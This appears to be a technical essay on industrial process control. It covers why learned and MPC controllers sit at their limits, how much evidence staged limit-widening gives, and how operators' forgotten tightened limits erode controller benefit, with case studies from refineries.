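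Engineers should calculate the excess separately for each limit. If the column is at 120 °C and the policy demands 123 °C, the demand is 1 °C beyond the ceiling at every update. After the range clamp has cut it to 122 °C, it exceeds the move limit by 1.5 °C, then 1.0, then 0.5, then nothing. The second excess disappears as the setpoint catches up and the first does not. (For a controller that searches only among permitted actions, engineers would have to count how often its choice lies on the edge of the permitted set.)

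### Why a policy goes to its limits

Sometimes the limit is the best place to be. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a standard result from optimal control. For many systems, the value of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is

$$b\,a-c(a)$$

where $b$ is the benefit per unit of action in the plant's present state and $c(a)$ is the cost of acting. If acting costs nothing, this is a straight line, and its highest point is at one end or the other unless $b$ is zero. The result is bang-bang control, which switches between the two extremes. If the cost is $|a|$, the best action is an extreme or zero. If it is $a^2$, the best action is $b/2$, which lies inside the range unless $b$ is large.

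Seyde and colleagues studied standard simulated robot tasks, most of which don't penalize actions. They modified four learning algorithms so that each policy could choose only the largest or smallest value of every action. These policies generally did about as well as ordinary ones, which often chose the extremes anyway. Adding penalties for large or abrupt actions made the policies smoother, but lowered performance on one robot. Where rewards were rare, the penalties discouraged exploration so much that the ordinary policies learned nothing. Steam valves wear out, unlike simulated robots, so a policy whose reward leaves out wear may earn a high reward while wearing out the valve.

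Details of training can affect how often a policy acts near its limits as much as the task does. Many algorithms give the policy a small bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to keep it exploring. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated walking model with 80 muscles in three ways. When they computed the bonus on the network's raw output, 71% of actions were within 5% of a limit. The figure was 30% without a bonus, and 19% when they computed the bonus after a squashing function had bounded the action. The raw bonus always rewards a wider spread and does nothing to keep the average action away from the limits. After squashing, actions crowded against a limit count as less random, so the bonus moves the average away from the limits.

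Switching off a policy's randomness at deployment may not keep its actions away from the limits. When He and colleagues did this with a policy whose actions were clipped, the share of actions near a limit fell only from 89% to 84%, because the policy's actions were extreme even without the randomness.

Time at the limits is also a poor measure of quality. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, used a simulated cart that has to stop at a target as soon as possible. The best plan is full thrust one way and then full thrust the other, so an optimal policy is always at a limit. A policy from a standard algorithm used at least 90% of full thrust on 32% of steps, reached the target every time, and took 31.6 steps on average against an optimum of about 30.3. A change to the training raised the share of steps near full thrust to 99%, but the policy then reached the target in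 only 2% of attempts because it no longer switched direction at the right moment. A third policy was near its limits only 5% of the time and still failed in 42% of attempts. Commands can also switch back and forth without saturating, as a flight controller's did for ten seconds in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*.

The remaining explanations have less to do with how the policy learned. The model behind it may be wrong, a large disturbance may need all the available authority, or the limit may be too tight. The chiller trials show how easily a limit can be too tight. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still deliver water at 45 °F. If engineers had also capped the chiller's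 setpoint at 45 °F, which would have seemed sensible, the controller would have spent hours at that cap while the supply water was 2 °F colder than the limit required.

| Explanation | Typical record | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum is at the limit | Long episodes at one end, steady demand | The benefit grows as predicted when the setpoint moves towards the limit |
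| The policy favours extremes | Large excess for small errors, often at both ends | Small changes to the measurements offline produce large jumps in demand |
| The model is wrong | Long episodes at one end, steady demand | The predicted benefit does not appear |
| A disturbance | Episodes start and end with a change in feed or weather | Operators made the same move in similar conditions before |
| The limit is too tight | Small excess in ordinary conditions | Older records show good operation beyond the limit |

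A policy may stay at a limit because the true optimum lies beyond it or because its model is wrong, and the operating record can look the same in both cases. Engineers can run an experiment to distinguish them before widening the limit. Suppose the column's policy stays at the 118 °C floor because its model predicts that each degree of cooling saves 1% of steam. Daily steam use varies with a standard deviation of 3%. Nine days at 118 °C and nine at 119 °C would give a standard error of 1.4% on the difference, which is larger than the predicted 1% saving. Between 118 and 122 °C, the predicted difference is 4%, nearly three standard errors, so 18 days would probably be enough. If the test shows no saving within the current range, engineers have no reason to look for one below 118 °C.

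### How much evidence a stage gives

The figure of 30 disturbances in the procedure comes from a short calculation. If each disturbance has a probability $p$ of causing a bad event, and the disturbances are independent, the probability of getting through $n$ of them without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a stage has 30 disturbances and no bad events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the bad-event rate is 9.5%, so the controller could still fail in nearly one disturbance out of ten. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 298 disturbances without a bad event. One bad event in 30 disturbances raises the bound to about 15%.

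The same formula gives the chance that a stage leads to the right decision. A controller that fails in 5% of disturbances still gets through 30 of them without a bad event 21% of the time. One that fails in 1% has a 26% chance of at least one bad event, which would hold it back. Thirty disturbances is a compromise between these two errors, and a plant where a bad event means an hour of poor product can accept fewer disturbances than a plant where it means a week.

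If each of the 840 hours at ENEOS counted as an independent test, the sample would be much larger, but the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 0.36% per hour, or one failure every 12 days. Counting by disturbance gives much the same answer. If the weather changed significantly every three days, the controller met about 12 disturbances, and the upper bound is 22% per disturbance, or one failure every two weeks. Checking the column every minute would give 60 times as many readings without lowering the bound on failures per day.

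Readings from consecutive hours are also not independent, because they share the same feed, weather and column state. If readings an hour apart have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ of them estimate an average about as precisely as $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent readings. With $r$ at 0.9, 840 readings are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. Shamass similarly does not treat 101 successive evaluations of a policy in a training run as 101 independent trials.

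The 35 days all fell in winter, and no formula can correct for the missing seasons. The following year was better evidence, as much because it covered every season as because it was longer. A year without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one every four months, and four years without one lower the bound to one every 16 months, provided that the controller and its limits don't change during that time.

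On the column, a disturbance counts towards a new stage only if the setpoint goes above the old ceiling. Suppose the engineers raise the ceiling from 122 to 123 °C, and the column then gets through 30 disturbances, six of which take the setpoint above 122 °C. The other 24 repeat the test of the previous stage, so for the added degree $n$ is 6 and the bound is 39%.

This makes the procedure slow. If two disturbances a week use the new part of the range, a stage takes 15 weeks, and the four widenings up to the full range take more than a year. Engineers can speed this up by deliberately changing the feed in small steps while an operator watches. They can also stop early if the demand has settled at 123.5 °C, since a ceiling of 128 °C would then add risk and no benefit. But they cannot wait long enough to rule out rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a serious accident happens less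 than once in 1,000 years, the column would have to run for 3,000 years without one, so protection against such accidents has to come from the alarms and trips.

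## How operators' tightened limits erode the benefit

Operators can narrow a controller's limits in a few seconds, even when engineers took more than a year to widen them. They usually have a reason, such as a storm, an unusual feed or a faulty sensor. The controller's benefit starts to erode when the reason no longer applies and nobody restores the limits.

### A cracking unit with no room left

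Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, was called to a refinery to examine the controls of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Several controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator and the downstream distillation columns, under an optimiser meant to find the most profitable operating point. The optimiser had been off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on controlled variables such as product quality. Nearly every basic controller was against a limit, so the optimiser had no degrees of freedom left.

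Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in both refineries and petrochemical plants. But he is one practitioner, and plants tend to call a consultant when something has gone wrong, so his experience is weak evidence of how many controllers have the problem.

Tightened limits are easy to lose track of. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues explain in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal after an operator tightens a limit, and by then staff may have forgotten the change. The MPC on the cracking unit at the Burnaby refinery in Canada has 104 variables, each with a measurement, a target and two limits, so there are more than 400 trends to check.

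A forgotten limit can also make the controller look faulty, because the optimiser has to use other variables to reach its targets, for example by cutting the feed rate. Someone who sees only the cut in feed may blame the controller and clamp the feed rate too.

### Putting a price on a limit

To decide which limits to restore first, engineers need to know what each one costs. The optimiser's own calculation can supply this. For each limit it gives a Lagrange multiplier, the improvement in the objective per unit of relaxation. For a high limit $b_i$,

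$$\lambda_i=-\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial b_i}$$

where $J^*$ is the lowest cost the optimiser can reach. A limit that isn't binding has a multiplier of zero.

A hypothetical process unit makes two products and has 100 units of cooling. The first product earns \$30 a tonne and needs two units of cooling for each tonne an hour. The second earns \$20 a tonne and needs one. The unit must make at least 27 tonnes an hour of the first product. The documented high limit on the second is 50 tonnes an hour, but an operator has lowered it to 40.

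The best plan is to make 40 tonnes an hour of the second product and use the remaining cooling to make 30 of the first, which earns \$1,700 an hour. If the limit on the second product rises to 41, production of the first drops to 29.5 and the unit earns \$1,705, so that limit has a multiplier of \$5. One more unit of cooling would allow another half tonne of the first product, so the cooling limit has a multiplier of \$15. The cooling limit has the larger multiplier, but the equipment sets it and operators can't change it, so the limit to restore is the one on the second product.

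Multipliers are exact only for small changes. Raising the second product's limit from 40 back to 50 tonnes an hour gains \$30 an hour, not the \$50 calculated from a multiplier of \$5 a tonne. The second product can't rise above 46 tonnes an hour, because by then the first is down to its minimum of 27 and the cooling is fully used. Engineers can get the right figure by solving the whole problem again with the limit restored, which takes one extra optimisation per tightened limit.

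### Two days at the Slovnaft refinery

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, applied both calculations to a cracking unit's main distillation column at Slovnaft, a refinery in Bratislava. A Honeywell MPC runs the column with 47 variables (23 CVs, 11 MVs and 13 measured disturbances, according to their conference slides). They built a steady-state copy of the controller's optimisation with 58 high and low limits and ran it on 48 hourly snapshots of plant data. They compared the limits in force with those in the controller's technical documentation.

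They describe one snapshot in detail. Eight limits were binding, and they set one aside because the variable had already gone past it. The other seven were:

| Limit | Multiplier | Tightened by operators | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV 2, high | 24,000,000 | No | Keep |
| CV 10, low | 21,000,000 | No | Keep |
| MV 4, low | 810,000 | No | Keep |
| CV 20, high | 9,999 | Yes | Restore |
| CV 8, high | 9,999 | Yes | Restore |
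| CV 14, low | 1,380 | No | Keep |
| CV 1, high | 100 | Yes | Restore |

The tool sorts the binding limits by multiplier and recommends restoring those that differ from their documented values. As in the two-product example, the largest multipliers are on limits that operators had not changed.

The three tightenings were small, between 0.28 and 1.83% according to the paper's text, though one row of its figures implies about 3%. The quick method was good enough for changes of this size. It ranked the tightened limits in the same order as solving the problem again did at all 48 snapshots. The results differed noticeably only for CV 1, where the quick method gave 100 and solving again gave 93.2. Each snapshot took about seven seconds.

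Operators restored the CV 20 limit after 12 hours. The other two looked more like forgotten limits, and Vargan and colleagues recommend investigating them. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers*, a poster by Vargan, Puk and colleagues on the same two days, shows that the CV 1 limit caused a loss for 47 of the 48 hours. The CV 1 loss was one of the smallest, at 325 units of the objective compared with 90,207 for CV 8. At that rate, the CV 1 limit would cause less loss in two days than the CV 8 limit caused in one hour.

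This suggests sorting the list by the total gain from restoring each limit to its documented value, rather than by multiplier. CV 20 and CV 8 have the same multiplier, but in the paper's figures one limit is 1 unit from its documented value and the other is 10 units away, so restoring the more distant one would gain about ten times as much. Sorting by total gain also avoids comparing multipliers in different units, such as a price per degree and a price per tonne.

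The round values of 9,999 and 100 also call for caution because they may just be penalty weights. The copy allows variables to cross soft limits at a penalty, and while a variable is past a limit, the multiplier equals the penalty weight. If so, these values reflect how the analysts weighted the limits more than what the refinery could earn.

The slides call the losses profit losses, but they are measured by an objective that mixes economic terms with penalties, not in money. The largest loss on the poster is about nine millionths of the objective's value. The study shows that operators' limits stay in force and that the software, which the refinery uses, can find them in seconds, but it doesn't show that the limits were expensive.

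### How often it happens

There seems to be no published survey of how many variables run clamped, only practitioners' impressions. In *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), two managers at Matrikon, which sells control-monitoring products, write that limits on critical MVs are "quite often" tight on controllers that are switched on. They blame poor control or a lack of training.

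The existing surveys don't isolate the benefit lost to operators' tightened limits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites average uptimes of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. It also reports that MPC and optimisation projects commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, but this includes losses from bad models, sticking valves and staff turnover. In a Japanese survey cited by Forbes and colleagues, 33% of MPC users said that dealing with performance deterioration from any cause was a major problem.

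Uptime does not measure clamping, because a fully clamped controller still counts as on. The Matrikon managers recommend measuring "effective utilisation", which accounts for how much freedom the controller has left. In a simple version, a controller that is on 95% of the time with seven of its ten MVs pinned scores 28.5%. Saudi Aramco's engineers track both uptime and saturated variables on more than 100 MPCs, at intervals from daily to weekly.

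Such a score should be read alongside the documented limits. Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner that a manipulated variable (MV) pegged at its limit produces no economic return. At Slovnaft, however, two of the MVs were at limits that operators had not changed, and the optimum may well lie there. Engineers should therefore count the variables held at a tightened limit separately.

### Who may change a limit

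Operators often have good reasons to tighten limits. The controller may lack an important constraint. If a pump on the column starts to vibrate above a certain flow and the controller has no vibration measurement, narrowing the flow range is the only way to make the controller avoid higher flows. A sensor may be drifting, or the operator may be weighing a small, steady loss against a rare disaster. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes a furnace where operators kept overly conservative temperature limits because too low a temperature could freeze the slag and stop production.

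A rough calculation shows how a worthwhile limit can stop being worthwhile within a week. If a tight limit costs \$50 an hour and a frozen furnace costs \$500,000, the limit is worth having whenever it cuts the chance of freezing by more than 1 in 10,000 per hour. It may easily do that during an upset. Once the furnace is steady again, it may not, and the limit then costs more than it saves.

According to Boder, most plants let operators change the limits on MVs and CVs themselves. This lets them respond at three in the morning without waiting for an engineer, and it encourages good operators to think about which constraints matter.

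A few sites lock most of the limits, so operators can switch the controller on or off but change only the limits they need to run the plant. Locking is meant to stop people from tightening the limits until the controller is useless, and to expose problems. Darby warned McMillan and Weiner that narrow limits can hide a controller's faults. With locked limits, operators switch a bad controller off, and engineers have to repair it. He saw a tendency towards giving operators fewer limits to change.

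The drawback of locking limits is that an operator who can't tighten one may switch off the whole controller to deal with a local problem. Suppose a controller earns \$1,000 an hour and one tightened limit would cost \$100 of that. If the limit is locked and the operator switches the controller off for eight hours until an engineer comes, the plant loses \$8,000. A forgotten limit takes 80 hours to lose as much. On these figures, locking saves money only if operators would otherwise leave limits tight for more than ten times as long as engineers take to respond.

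For a learned controller, the rule from the column's widening procedure is probably better than either policy. It lets operators tighten any limit, since they are likely to notice odd behaviour first, but requires a signature to widen one beyond its approved value. Training also helps. Forbes and colleagues report clearly better use of MPC at Saudi Aramco sites where operators take a basic course and talk regularly with the engineers.

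### When the controller cannot replan

When an operator tightens a limit, an MPC recovers part of the loss by replanning. Before the operator stepped in, the best plan for the two-product unit was 27 tonnes an hour of the first product and 46 of the second, earning \$1,730 an hour. When the operator capped the second at 40, the optimiser used the freed cooling to raise the first to 30, which limited the loss to \$30 an hour.

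Now put a stored policy in its place, one that learned the original optimum but doesn't receive the limits as inputs. It still requests 27 and 46. The clamp cuts the second request to 40, the first stays at 27, and six units of cooling go unused. The unit earns \$1,610, so the same cap costs \$120 an hour, four times as much. (A policy that measures spare cooling might have learned to use it, but only if training included such cases.)

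The multiplier is therefore the wrong measure of a tightened limit's effect on this kind of controller, because it assumes that everything else adjusts. Engineers should instead simulate the policy itself with the tightened limit and with the approved one, and compare the results.

Replanning has its own drawback, because it can suddenly reverse the direction in which an MV moves. In a small two-MV example from Elnawawi and colleagues, clamping a CV shifts the optimum to a different corner of the permitted region, so the first MV has to move the opposite way. On a real plant, that could mean less feed or more steam. Some operators might prefer a stored policy because it wouldn't make that reversal. But it would go on losing money unnoticed, since none of its other outputs would change to draw attention to the clamp.

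### Reasons, expiry times and alerts

The average number of limits tightened at any time is the rate at which operators tighten them multiplied by how long each one stays tightened. If operators tighten two limits a week and each stays tightened for 12 hours, the average is 0.14. If each stays tightened for ten weeks, the average is 20, over a third of the limits in the Slovnaft study. Operators should stay free to tighten limits, so the way to lower the average is to shorten the duration.

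In one possible arrangement for the invented column, which is a composite example, the operator selects a reason from a short list when entering the new limit: disturbance, instrument fault, equipment problem, or distrust of the controller. The system also sets an expiry time for the limit, by default the end of the shift.

When a tightened limit expires, the software should prompt the operator to either restore the original limit or renew the tightened one. The pump may still be vibrating, and restoring the limit automatically could do more harm than leaving a forgotten tight limit in place. If nobody answers, the limit stays tight and goes onto the engineers' list for the day.

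Restoring a limit also changes how the plant runs. An operator may have lowered the column's ceiling to 121 °C, with the policy outputting 128 °C ever since. When the ceiling returns to 122 °C, the setpoint will start climbing at the next update. Someone should be watching when that happens, and if operators tightened the limit because of a disturbance, the feed should be steady before they restore it.

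The engineers' list could show each tightened limit that is binding, with its age, reason and estimated loss, sorted by largest loss first. Tightened limits that aren't binding cause no loss for now and can go at the bottom. The list should not be an alarm, because a forgotten limit rarely needs a response within minutes and operators already have enough alarms.

The reasons operators log for tightening a limit become more useful as they accumulate. If three shifts tighten the same limit in every cold spell, the controller may lack a constraint, or the approved limit may be wrong for winter. After a few renewals, engineers should either fix the cause or make the tighter value official. For a learned policy, "Controller not trusted" is the most important entry, because it may be the first sign of a fault that the clamp is hiding. Hours run under such a limit also shouldn't count towards the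 next widening.

Some operators will pick the first reason on the list just to dismiss the question, so engineers need a check that doesn't depend on operators' answers. Kern (2020), in *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry's missing advance process control metric)*, suggests charting the 25 loops where operators most often change a setpoint, an output or a mode by hand. Kern sells a rival to MPC, but any modern control system can produce the chart, and engineers could count limit changes too. Darby also recommends a periodic joint review of all limits by operations, planning and control staff. Planners should take part because some limits depend on what the plant is selling, for example when a refinery shifts from gasoline to diesel for the winter.
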